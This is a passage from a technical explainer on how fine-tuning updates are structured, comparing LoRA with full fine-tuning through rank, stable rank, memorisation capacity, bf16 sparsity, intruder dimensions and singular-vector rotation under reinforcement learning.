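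The estimate does not explain the gap in code instruction tuning. By the same method, that dataset contains about 73 million bits, and the rank-64 adapter could hold about 320 million. Yet the adapter scored 0.417, compared with 0.497 for full fine-tuning. Part of this mismatch may come from the measures used, since two models with similar loss per token can differ in how often they write a complete program that works. If that does not account for the whole gap, something other than storage capacity limited the adapter.

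### The effect of the learning rate

One possible explanation is optimisation. In Biderman and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. Of the rates they tried, only the best one brought LoRA to at least 90% of its top score, whereas full fine-tuning also reached 90% of its own top score at two other rates on code and three on mathematics.

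Biderman and colleagues used learning rates in their pretraining runs that look low for LoRA by the tenfold rule. They used the same rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning on code, and a rate only four times higher for LoRA on mathematics. The rule does not transfer exactly, because they multiplied the adapter's output by 2 at every rank, while Thinking Machines Lab's setting gives a multiplier of 1/8 at rank 256, so the same learning rate changes the model by different amounts. The optimisers also differed. A higher rate might have narrowed the pretraining gap, but the published results are not enough to tell.

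A smaller experiment shows how much an untuned learning rate can affect the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 random seeds per method. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning of an encoder model scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. A search then found better rates, which raised LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. LoRA's gain was larger than the original gap between the methods. Both of the better rates were a quarter of the original ones, so LoRA's rate was still ten times full fine-tuning's.

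The same problem affects claims that a modified LoRA beats the ordinary kind. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared several variants with ordinary LoRA and found that all reached similar peak performance once each had a suitable learning rate.

### Changing the rank without adding parameters

Raising r in LoRA increases both the rank limit and the number of trained parameters, so a comparison across ranks cannot tell which of the two matters. Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RandLoRA*, separated them with the update

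ΔW = B₁Λ₁AΓ₁ + B₂Λ₂AΓ₂ + … + BₙΛₙAΓₙ

The B matrices and A are random, thin and frozen. Training changes only the diagonal matrices Λ and Γ, which rescale individual coordinates. Each term has a low rank, but the sum can reach full rank with enough terms. The method can still have about as many trained values as an ordinary LoRA adapter.

The clearest test used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 22 image-classification datasets. All versions trained the same number of parameters. LoRA at rank 32 averaged 83.7% accuracy. RandLoRA averaged 83.6% at the same rank, 85.3% at rank 384 and 86.0% at rank 768. Since the two methods were about equal at rank 32, RandLoRA's random matrices don't explain the gain, and the rank limit itself reduced accuracy in this test.

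The result holds less well for other models. For DINOv2, LoRA was already close to full fine-tuning. Albert and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's pretraining, which leaves features ready for classification, so the weights need little adjustment. On commonsense questions, language models trained on 170,000 examples scored only 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with the full-rank method than with rank-32 LoRA. With 15,000 examples, Llama-3-8B scored 1.8 points higher with LoRA.

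The CLIP experiment also does not show that a full-rank update builds more mechanisms. Most of the extra rank comes from frozen random matrices, so a high rank here means a limited number of trained values can act on more directions. The pretrained model may already have used many of those directions.

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Intrinsic Dimensionality Alignment*, used the gradient to estimate the right rank. The gradient is the matrix of small weight changes that would reduce the loss fastest at a given moment in training. They measured its entropy-based effective rank, which they called "gradient intrinsic dimensionality", though it is unrelated to the intrinsic dimension in the random-subspace experiments. Their estimate could be more than 100 times LoRA's rank.

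Their method, RaLoRA, sets each adapter's rank by this estimate while keeping the number of parameters constant. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes RaLoRA as splitting an adapter into blocks along the diagonal. For example, a rank-8 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix trains 65,536 parameters. Four blocks of 1024 by 1024, each with rank 8, train the same number but can reach a combined rank of 32. Ye and colleagues report that RaLoRA outperforms ordinary LoRA by more than 5 percentage points on both GSM8K and HumanEval.

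These gains suggest that ordinary LoRA uses its parameters inefficiently. They are weaker evidence that the tasks need a high-rank update, because a gradient describes one moment of training, and random batch sampling adds noise that itself has a high effective rank. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) also criticises using effective rank alone to distribute parameters, and combines it with a measure of how strongly each matrix affects the loss.

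In reinforcement learning, gradients may be a poorer guide to where rank is needed. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) allocated rank by gradient size under GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with equal ranks, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Memorising random identifiers

In *MoRA*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which pretrained knowledge could not help. They generated 10,000 pairs of random 32-digit hexadecimal identifiers and trained Llama-2-7B to produce the second identifier given the first.

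They compared LoRA with their method, MoRA, which replaces LoRA's two thin matrices with one square matrix of the same total size. For a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, a rank-8 LoRA adapter has as many trained numbers as a 256 by 256 square matrix. Fixed rules compress the input to 256 numbers and expand the output again, so the update can have rank up to 256 instead of 8. The table shows the percentage of characters that each model got right.

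| Training steps | LoRA, r = 8 | MoRA, same size as r = 8 | LoRA, r = 256 | MoRA, same size as r = 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 70.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 700 | 10.7 | 87.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 900 | 54.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

MoRA memorised the pairs sooner than LoRA with the same number of parameters, and at the larger size it kept pace with full fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues conclude that low-rank updates limit how much a model can memorise. But rank-256 LoRA also eventually reached 100%, so for that adapter the difference was in speed.

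Even the rank-8 adapter probably had enough capacity to store the identifiers. The 10,000 target identifiers contain at most 1.28 million bits. A rank-8 adapter on all linear layers of this model has about 20 million parameters, which could hold some 40 million bits at 2 bits each. Despite having roughly thirty times the space it needed, the adapter was still at 54% after 900 steps. Each batch contained 1,000 pairs, and Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA trained poorly with large batches. However, that penalty did not depend on rank, and here a higher rank clearly helped.

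On ordinary tasks, MoRA helped mainly where training had to add knowledge. After continued pretraining on financial text, MoRA scored 67.1 and LoRA 64.0, both at the size of a rank-8 adapter, while full fine-tuning scored 69.6. On instruction following and GSM8K, MoRA and LoRA were about equal.

### Storing facts and building mechanisms

Jiang and colleagues go further and propose that low-rank updating works well when a task relies on what the model already knows and can do, but poorly when training has to add knowledge or capabilities. This comes close to claiming that construction needs high rank. However, the identifier task adds knowledge without clearly requiring a new capability, so it cannot support the claim about capabilities.

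The distinction matters because a model can store a new fact using a mechanism it already has. Some researchers describe MLP layers as memories in which a pattern in the input, the key, triggers a stored output, the value. If pretraining has built such a memory, fine-tuning can add a new pair of identifiers as one more entry without changing how entries are retrieved. Memorising many facts would then take a lot of capacity but still reuse the same mechanism.

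Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*. They trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to recall the phone numbers of fictional people, and separately to accept false statements about real things. Across ranks from 2 to 1,024, higher-rank adapters memorised more, and at any fixed rank performance fell as the number of entries grew. Every phone number has the same format and calls for the same kind of recall, so an adapter can need a higher rank just because the list is longer.

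In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured storage directly by training models on sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. In a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on its rank and position, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. At about the same number of parameters, adapters on MLP layers stored 51% more than adapters on attention layers, consistent with the MLP advantage that Thinking Machines Lab found.

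Tan and colleagues also attached the adapters to a frozen model with random weights. A rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter there, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained model, because the values in the frozen output layer were too small to express a confident prediction. After they added a single trainable number to rescale the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. An update can thus hold about as much information when there are no pretrained mechanisms to reuse as when there are many, so we can't tell from the amount stored whether the update built a new mechanism for retrieving the information or used an existing one.

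A new mechanism may need very little capacity. The logical AND in the previous section, for example, appeared when one number changed. A capacity shortfall and the construction of a new mechanism can therefore each occur without the other.

HumanEval and GSM8K lie between these cases. Their problems are meant to be new to the model, so it cannot solve them just by recalling training examples. But writing Python also depends on facts, such as the names of library functions and the order of their arguments, and 20 billion tokens of code contain many such facts. The scores do not show whether full fine-tuning leads in code pretraining because the model knows more of these facts, works through problems better, or both.

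Tan and colleagues compared the information in an update with the skill it produced. They taught the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, once by supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. At equal accuracy, the supervised adapter stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. They also planted random two-digit secrets in some training answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in those secrets, while GRPO stored none because the model rarely guessed a secret and so received no reward for one.

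## The spectrum of the update that full fine-tuning leaves

Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of its update in advance, so the rank of the finished update might show how many directions a task needs. Biderman and colleagues measured this rank, partly to explain why LoRA had performed worse than full fine-tuning on code.

### The updates from Python pretraining

Biderman and colleagues took fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B at eight points in the code pretraining, from 0.25 billion to 20 billion tokens. They computed the SVD of the pretrained matrices, the fine-tuned matrices and ΔW, and counted how many directions it took to capture 90% of each matrix's energy.

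The paper's detailed example is a 4096 by 4096 attention query matrix in layer 26. The pretrained matrix needs about 2,000 of its 4,096 directions. Fine-tuning barely changed its spectrum, and the spectrum of the update, ΔW, had much the same shape at a smaller scale, so the update also needs about half of the available directions.

The update had high rank throughout the model even at the first checkpoint, when its 90% energy rank was already 10 to 100 times the ranks people typically choose for LoRA. Relative to a rank-16 adapter, that would be 160 to 1,600 directions. The rank rose with more training data, was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and seemed lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

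Biderman and colleagues suggest that these high ranks may explain part of LoRA's shortfall, but they caution that full fine-tuning might find a high-rank solution even when a low-rank one exists, and that reconstructing ΔW may take more directions than the task needs. They also analysed only continued pretraining, so updates from instruction tuning could have lower ranks. They found that adding weak, independent Gaussian noise to a weight matrix gives similar spectra, and concluded that the spectra from full fine-tuning are not extraordinary.

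### What pure noise would give

The comparison with noise can be worked out by arithmetic, without training anything. The singular values of a large square matrix of independent Gaussian numbers follow the quarter-circle law. If we scale the matrix so that its largest singular value is about 2, the density at each value s between 0 and 2 is

(1/π)√(4 − s²)

The squared singular values then average 1, so a 4096 by 4096 matrix has a total energy of about 4,096. The share of that energy in singular values below some cut-off t is

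(1/π)∫₀ᵗ s²√(4 − s²) ds

This share reaches 10% at t ≈ 0.79, and about 49% of the singular values lie below that point. The other 51%, or about 2,090 directions, hold 90% of the energy.

The figure of about 2,000 for the query matrix is close to what ΔW would give if it had no structure at all. But the pretrained matrix also needs about 2,000 directions, and it surely contains a great deal of learned structure. Since the measure gives nearly the same value for a trained matrix and for random numbers, we can't use it to determine whether ΔW is structured or just noise.

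Some of the gap between MLP and attention matrices could come from their shapes. Llama-2-7B's MLP matrices measure 4,096 by 11,008, and noise in a rectangular matrix spreads its energy more evenly than noise in a square one. Pure noise of that shape needs about 71% of the 4,096 possible directions, or roughly 2,900, by the rectangular version of the same calculation.

Now suppose that training adds one strong direction to the square noise matrix, with a singular value of 4, twice the largest value in the noise. On a plot of the spectrum, this value would be clearly separate from the others. The direction has an energy of 16, about 0.4% of the new total of 4,112. The 90% energy rank falls by about two, from roughly 2,090. This too is arithmetic, but it shows how an update could contain an obvious learned direction and still look entirely diffuse by the 90% energy rank. The stable rank, by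 contrast, falls from 1,024 to 257, because its denominator is the square of the largest singular value.

### Reinforcement learning changes few weights but nearly every direction

A weight update can also be sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, including methods that learn from human preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by at most 0.00001, which the paper counts as unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. Yet in the four reinforcement-learning models whose ranks the paper reports, the update matrices averaged 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank.

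The two results are compatible. A 4096 by 4096 diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal is 99.98% zeros and still has full rank. Enough changes scattered irregularly across a matrix will nearly always give almost full rank. The high rank rules out an update confined to a few rows or columns, but it doesn't show how strong each direction is or whether the task depends on that direction.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They recorded which weights had changed by the end of a full training run, then repeated the run from the same starting model with the same data and settings, but with the gradient set to zero for the weights that had not changed. They did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and for PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards steps within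 an answer.

| Method | Weights that match the full run | Test average, all weights trained | Test average, subnetwork only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 94.0% | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| PRIME | 90.5% | 69.8 | 72.2 |

With a looser tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. The DPO test average covers five sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, and the PRIME average covers mathematics problems at five difficulty levels.

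The experiment shows that the weights outside the subnetwork needed no visible change, but it doesn't show that the weights inside it work together as a mechanism. In the PRIME model, 23% of about 7 billion weights changed, so the subnetwork contains well over a billion. It could also be chosen only after a full run had finished. The other weights ended that run close to their starting values, so freezing them and training again should give nearly the same model.

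### Does rounding produce the sparsity?

All of these models stored their weights in bf16, whose limited precision can hide small changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their reinforcement learning in float32, which has 24 significant bits instead of 8. The models performed identically to those trained in bf16, but the sparsity disappeared. Every algorithm they tried, supervised or reinforcement learning, gave a full-rank update. Ordinary rank therefore could not explain why supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in their experiments.

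In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) traced the sparsity to the limited precision of bf16. At each step, about 99% of the weights have a nonzero gradient, but about 99% keep the same bf16 value. A change must be roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter that value. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, a single step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in their runs. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, so crossing it would take about 13 steps in the same direction.

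Many training systems keep a second copy of the weights in float32, where small steps can accumulate until they are large enough to change the bf16 weights. This is why far more bf16 weights change over a whole run than in one step. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports similar magnitudes for Qwen3-8B, where most weights lie between 0.001 and 0.1 and most single-step changes between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the two copies and found that after each update, more than 99.4% of the float32 weights had changed, but fewer than 1% of the bf16 weights had. In FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16, 2.4% of the weights had changed.

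Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding makes the sparsity visible but argue that it is not the whole cause. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 misclassifies some weights because the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with their size, so the paper uses a tolerance proportional to each weight. By this measure, 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, as the rounding explanation predicts.

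They object that the training software accumulates changes in float32. They argue that precision alone could not produce the pattern if steps fell at random, so reinforcement learning must keep favouring the same parts of the network. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights changed in both models by the number changed in at least one. In one transformer block, this ratio averaged 0.55–0.60, depending on the matrix, while chance would give 0.37–0.47. The changes also formed stripes along rows or columns, and the leading singular vectors rotated less than under supervised fine-tuning.

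Rounding could also account for some of the overlap. An update survives rounding only if it exceeds a threshold proportional to the weight's size, so small weights change first, and models that share a starting point have the same small weights. Rounding may not fully explain the stripes, unless small weights also cluster in rows and columns. Either way, a pattern that recurs across datasets probably comes more from the pretrained model than from any mechanism that one of those datasets required.

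The sparsity of the update also depends on how far the training data are from the model's own outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's outputs left only 6.8–7.7% unchanged. Sparsity is not specific to reinforcement learning. It seems to occur when training makes only small adjustments, which can still have full rank.

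### The effect of the optimiser

The choice of optimiser can change the update's rank even when performance stays about the same. In a follow-up paper, *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained the same models by reinforcement learning with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW adds momentum, a running average of past gradients, and divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. A weight with consistently small gradients can therefore move about as far as one with large gradients.

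They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with both of these optimisers and with two others that each keep only one of AdamW's additions. The scores are averages over six tests with answers of up to about 3,000 tokens.

| Optimiser | Momentum | Per-weight scaling | Effective rank of the update | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 88% | 55.6 |
| RMSProp | no | yes | 85% | 57.5 |
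| SGD with momentum | yes | no | 26% | 47.1 |
| SGD | no | no | 26% | 55.8 |

AdamW and SGD reached almost the same score, but AdamW's update had more than three times the effective rank of SGD's. Updates had high rank when the optimizer scaled each weight's step separately, and momentum made little difference. This makes sense because per-weight scaling enlarges the many small entries of a gradient to roughly the size of its large ones, which spreads the update's energy over more directions.

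Rounding complicates this comparison as well. SGD left 99.99% of Qwen3-8B's weights unchanged. At that share, a 4096 by 4096 matrix would have about 1,700 changed entries. Each can add at most 1 to the rank, so the rank could not exceed about 41% of the maximum. This limit does not fully explain the low rank, however. When a smaller model was trained on synthetic puzzles and programming-style tasks, SGD changed 0.16% of the weights, enough for full rank, but the effective rank was still about 26%.

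This is a serious problem for using rank to tell whether fine-tuning built new mechanisms or reused existing ones. If models trained with AdamW and SGD learn the task equally well but the AdamW update has three times the rank, most of the difference presumably comes from how the optimisers distribute changes, and it would be unsafe to infer that AdamW built more mechanisms.

### LoRA updates use few of the directions they are allowed

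With LoRA, the finished update often has far fewer strong directions than its nominal rank allows. *PoLAR* (Lion, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on commonsense questions with rank-32 adapters, the stable rank of the updates was close to 1 in many layers and as low as 1.06 in one MLP matrix. At 1.06, the strongest direction holds 1/1.06, or about 94%, of the energy, so the 90% energy rank is 1. The paper also reports similarly low values in LoRA weights that other researchers had published.

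Each row of ΔW adjusts one output, and with a stable rank this low, nearly all the rows are multiples of the same input direction. The update therefore makes almost every output respond more, or less, to one pattern in the input. The update's other 31 directions are weak.

This could be because the task needs only one direction or because LoRA has trouble using the rest. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping varied the nominal rank from 1 to the full dimension of the layer in two sizes of RoBERTa, on three language-understanding tasks. The update's stable rank stayed within a narrow range and grew much more slowly than the nominal rank. Even at full dimension, where LoRA could represent any update, it often did not approach the one that full fine-tuning learned. This suggests that the difference comes from the training process rather than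 the rank limit.

One known cause is LoRA's scaling factor α/r, which shrinks if the user raises r and keeps α fixed. According to *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023), the gradients then collapse as the rank grows, so a high-rank adapter learns no better than a very low-rank one. The paper suggests this may have misled Hu and colleagues into concluding that very low ranks are enough. The optimiser also matters. In *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026), single steps of AdamW on a rank-128 adapter had a high ordinary rank but a low stable rank. Steps of Muon, an optimiser that treats each matrix as a whole and evens out the singular values of its steps, used more directions.

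Researchers disagree about whether a low stable rank is harmful. Lion and colleagues consider it a waste of capacity. Their method, PoLAR, writes the update as XΘYᵀ, where the columns of X and of Y are perpendicular unit vectors and Θ is a small trainable matrix. In the MLP matrix where LoRA had a stable rank of 1.06, PoLAR reached 5.49. It also outperformed LoRA on three groups of benchmarks. Awofeso and colleagues think that staying close to low rank is what makes LoRA work. In their experiments, accuracy fell once the stable rank of the whole adapted matrix, W + ΔW, passed a threshold that differed between tasks and models.

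The two results do not directly conflict, because one concerns ΔW and the other W + ΔW. PoLAR changes the optimiser as well as the form of the adapter, so its gains may not come from the higher stable rank. Both studies show that an adapter's nominal rank is a poor estimate of how many directions it uses, which can be far fewer.

### Which measures respond to learned structure

The table extends the earlier noise calculation to show how the measures change when learned directions are added to diffuse drift, meaning small changes in all directions with no common pattern. Each strong direction has a singular value twice as large as the noise's largest. The values are calculated rather than measured, for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and all except the ordinary rank are rounded to the nearest ten.

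| Measure | Noise alone | With one strong direction | With ten strong directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 90% energy rank | 2,090 | 2,090 | 2,070 |
| Participation ratio | 2,050 | 2,000 | 1,680 |
| Stable rank | 1,020 | 260 | 270 |

The ordinary rank and the 90% energy rank mostly reflect the drift. Ten strong directions together hold less than 4% of the energy, so they hardly affect either measure. The participation ratio changes a little more. The stable rank changes a lot with the first strong direction but is slightly higher with ten than with one, so it can show that at least one direction stands out, but not how many.

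Altaf's instruction-tuned model fits this picture, since its stable rank was much further below the noise value than its 90% energy rank was. This picture would also explain how full-parameter reinforcement learning can produce a nearly full-rank update even though the rank-1 part accounts for almost all of the gain in reasoning.

But a low stable rank does not prove that an update has learned structure either. LoRA's scaling and the choice of optimiser can affect the stable rank, and a learned change spread over many weak directions might have almost the same stable rank as noise. Even when the strong direction comes from the task, we cannot tell from the stable rank whether that direction amplifies an existing path or adds a new one, as with updates A and B in the three-by-three example.

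## New singular vectors after low-rank adaptation

Researchers compare the singular vectors of the fine-tuned and pretrained matrices to see whether an update strengthens an old direction or adds a new one. Shuttleworth and colleagues counted the new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, after LoRA and after full fine-tuning, and found them mainly after LoRA.

### Counting intruder dimensions

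A singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The published formula omits the absolute value, but the count needs it, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

The counting algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the SVD of the pretrained and the fine-tuned matrix.
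2. Take the k strongest left singular vectors, the output directions, of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compare each one with every pretrained left singular vector, and count it if all the cosines are below ε.
4. Repeat for every weight matrix in the model and add up the counts.

Shuttleworth and colleagues mostly used k = 10 and tried a range of values for ε. Llama-2-7B has 224 attention and MLP matrices, so k = 10 means checking 2,240 vectors.

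They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks covering sentiment, entailment, duplicate questions, fact checking and two kinds of common sense. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally well on most of these. On MultiNLI, for example, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and LoRA between 86.8% and 87.4%, depending on the rank. Differences in the weights therefore can't be explained simply by LoRA learning the task less well. Training larger models was too expensive, so they analysed published ones: the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics, and four versions of the older LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions.

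### How a vector can differ from every member of a basis

The left singular vectors of a square matrix form a basis, so every output direction is a combination of them. In high dimensions, however, a new vector can still be only very weakly similar to each of the old ones.

The squared cosines between a direction and the n vectors of an orthonormal basis add up to 1, so at least one is 1/n or more, and the largest cosine is at least 1/√n. This minimum is 0.71 in two dimensions, but 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. A direction that reaches the minimum is an equal mixture of all the basis vectors. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.06. RoBERTa-base has 768 dimensions, where the minimum is 0.036 and the largest cosine for a random direction is typically about 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 is far above the values for both 768 and 4,096 dimensions.

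A vector can also fall below the threshold when it is far from random. For example, an equal mixture of the 16 strongest pretrained output directions has a cosine of 1/√16 = 0.25 with each of them, so it counts as an intruder at ε = 0.5 even though it lies entirely within their span. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have only 0.4% of its squared length in that span. The count doesn't distinguish a vector that recombines outputs the matrix already produced strongly from one that lies almost entirely outside them.

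### Which models have them

| Model and training | Intruders among the 10 strongest vectors |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA with r = 1 to 16, α = 2r | yes |
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA with r = 64, α = 2r | none or very few |
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA with r = 64, α = 8 | many |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA with r up to 256 | yes |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA with r = 2048, mathematics | none |
| Full fine-tuning, all models | almost none |

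The result for full fine-tuning holds even for thresholds of about 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, a vector can count as new even when a single old vector accounts for up to 81% of its squared length, so full fine-tuning must have kept nearly all the leading output directions close to where they were. Their singular values also stayed similar.

The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning is less consistent beyond the ten strongest vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed ε at 0.5 and examined growing shares of each matrix. LoRA usually still had more intruders, but on code the two methods had very similar numbers throughout the matrix. They suggest this is because code differs so much from natural language. If so, full fine-tuning can also produce many intruders, though mostly weak ones, when the data are unfamiliar.

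### What changes the number of intruders

Some of the fall in intruders at high rank in the table may come from a lower learning rate, because the RoBERTa experiments changed the learning rate along with the rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues set α = 2r and kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024, so the learning rate fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. In a separate experiment on MultiNLI at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders, although test accuracy was similar after five passes through the data.

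Whether an adapter has intruders depends on the scaling constant α as well as its nominal rank. With α = 8 at every rank, even very high-rank adapters had intruders. On MultiNLI, the updates of a rank-768 adapter had an entropy effective rank below 50 with α = 8 and above 100 with α = 2r, compared with more than 400 for full fine-tuning.

To test whether LoRA's product of two matrices contributes to intruders, they set A to random values with all its singular values equal to 1, froze it, and trained only B. The number of strong intruders dropped sharply. They argue that when both matrices train, multiplying them exaggerates the differences between strong and weak directions. If B and A each stretch one direction 3 times as much as the others, and those directions line up, the product stretches that direction 9 times as much.

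More training data also produced more intruders at rank 8, up to a point. At rank 1 the number was similar across dataset sizes, perhaps because such a small adapter has little room for more. Changing the random seed made almost no difference across five runs. Within a run, an intruder grows gradually, its singular value rising and its direction turning as training proceeds. A component outside the old directions can produce an intruder once it is large enough.

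Intruders also appeared in all four LoRA variants that Shuttleworth and colleagues tried on MultiNLI. AdaLoRA distributes rank between matrices, LoRA+ uses different learning rates for A and B, and VeRA trains only scaling values around frozen random matrices. PiSSA starts its adapter from the strongest pretrained directions and trains them directly. It still had many intruders, so starting from pretrained directions does not guarantee that training will preserve them. At rank 64, the variants tended to have very few intruders.

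Intruders are hard to interpret as signs of what a task required, because the same model can learn the task to about the same accuracy with many intruders or almost none, depending on the learning rate, α and the training method.

### Near-equal singular values

Singular vectors can also turn a lot when the matrix hardly changes. Let W = diag(1.001, 1), and suppose the update adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The update is only 1% of the size of W, but it turns both singular vectors by about 44 degrees, and the new top output direction is (0.72, 0.69). If W is diag(2, 1) instead, the same update turns them by only 0.6 degrees.

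The first matrix scales its two directions by almost the same amount, so a very small difference determines which one counts as the strongest. When more singular values are nearly equal, small updates can mix more vectors and push the best cosine lower. A mixture of 16 vectors, like the one above, could arise this way without any important change in what the matrix does. This is mostly a risk for the weaker singular values, which tend to lie closer together than the strongest few, so it is a bigger problem for counts that cover the whole matrix than for counts with k = 10.

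One remedy is to compare spaces instead of single vectors, by measuring the principal angles between the space spanned by the k leading output directions before training and the space spanned by the k leading output directions after it. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of UₖᵀUₖ′, where the columns of Uₖ and Uₖ′ are the old and new directions. Mixing directions within the space does not change the angles. In the two-by-two example, the angle is 44 degrees for k = 1, but both angles are zero for k = 2.

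The choice of k still matters, because the cut may fall between two near-equal singular values. A classical theorem by Wedin limits the sine of the largest principal angle to roughly

‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update. A small update can rotate the leading space a long way only if the gap at the cut is also small.

### Rotation under reinforcement learning

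*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu et al.) measured principal angles for both input and output directions in a Qwen3-8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then RLVR, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model after more than 3,000 steps of RLVR. The best-controlled comparison used supervised and RLVR versions of Qwen3-14B that started from the same base and performed equally well on mathematics. In each case, RLVR rotated the leading subspaces only slightly and left the singular values nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools and models trained on human preferences also showed little rotation.

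Supervised fine-tuning rotated the leading spaces substantially here, but this can be consistent with the finding that full fine-tuning almost never produces intruders. A rotation can be large compared with that under RLVR and still leave every leading vector with a recognisable counterpart. For example, a vector that turns by 40 degrees keeps a cosine of 0.77 with its old position, so it is not an intruder at ε = 0.5. The models and the amount of training also differed.

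Zhu and colleagues argue that the rotation is small because each RLVR step stays close to the current model's behaviour, which limits the size of ΔW and therefore, by Wedin's theorem, the rotation. However, their argument covers only a single step, and thousands of small steps could add up to a large rotation. They also propose that RLVR actively avoids the strongest directions. Separating avoidance from the effect of a smaller update would require comparing supervised and RLVR updates of equal size, and matching the models on mathematics does not ensure that the updates are equal in size.

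Zhu and colleagues also found that RLVR changes principal weights, which have the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of their matrix, less often than chance would predict. Rounding to bf16, which hides small changes to large weights, could produce part of this effect. In another test, they rotated the internal coordinates of some layers without changing what the model computed. Independent runs on the original and rotated models then no longer changed the same positions in those layers. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the update. But a rotation changes what each position in the matrix refers to, so the overlap would probably disappear under most explanations.

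Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that restricted which weights were trained. When only the principal half was trained, the model moved away from its starting behaviour most slowly and its accuracy suffered. When only the small and non-principal weights were trained, about 70% of the parameters, the model closely followed the full run. RLVR evidently does not need to change the weights that contribute most to the leading directions.

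### Unchanged strengths and changed vectors

Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, examined the singular values more closely in the same kind of long RLVR run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The change in the singular values was about 0.01% of the size of the pretrained matrices and 3% of the size of the whole update, so the update was roughly 0.3% of the size of the pretrained weights. The spectrum stays almost the same while the input and output vectors change, which they call near-isospectrality.

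A small random update would also barely change the singular values. An n by n matrix can change in n² independent ways, but to first order only n of them alter its singular values, so about 1/n of the update's energy (its squared norm) goes into changing them. As a share of the norm, this is 1/√n, or about 1.6% for n = 4,096. The share measured in a separate run on Qwen3-4B was also about 1.6%.

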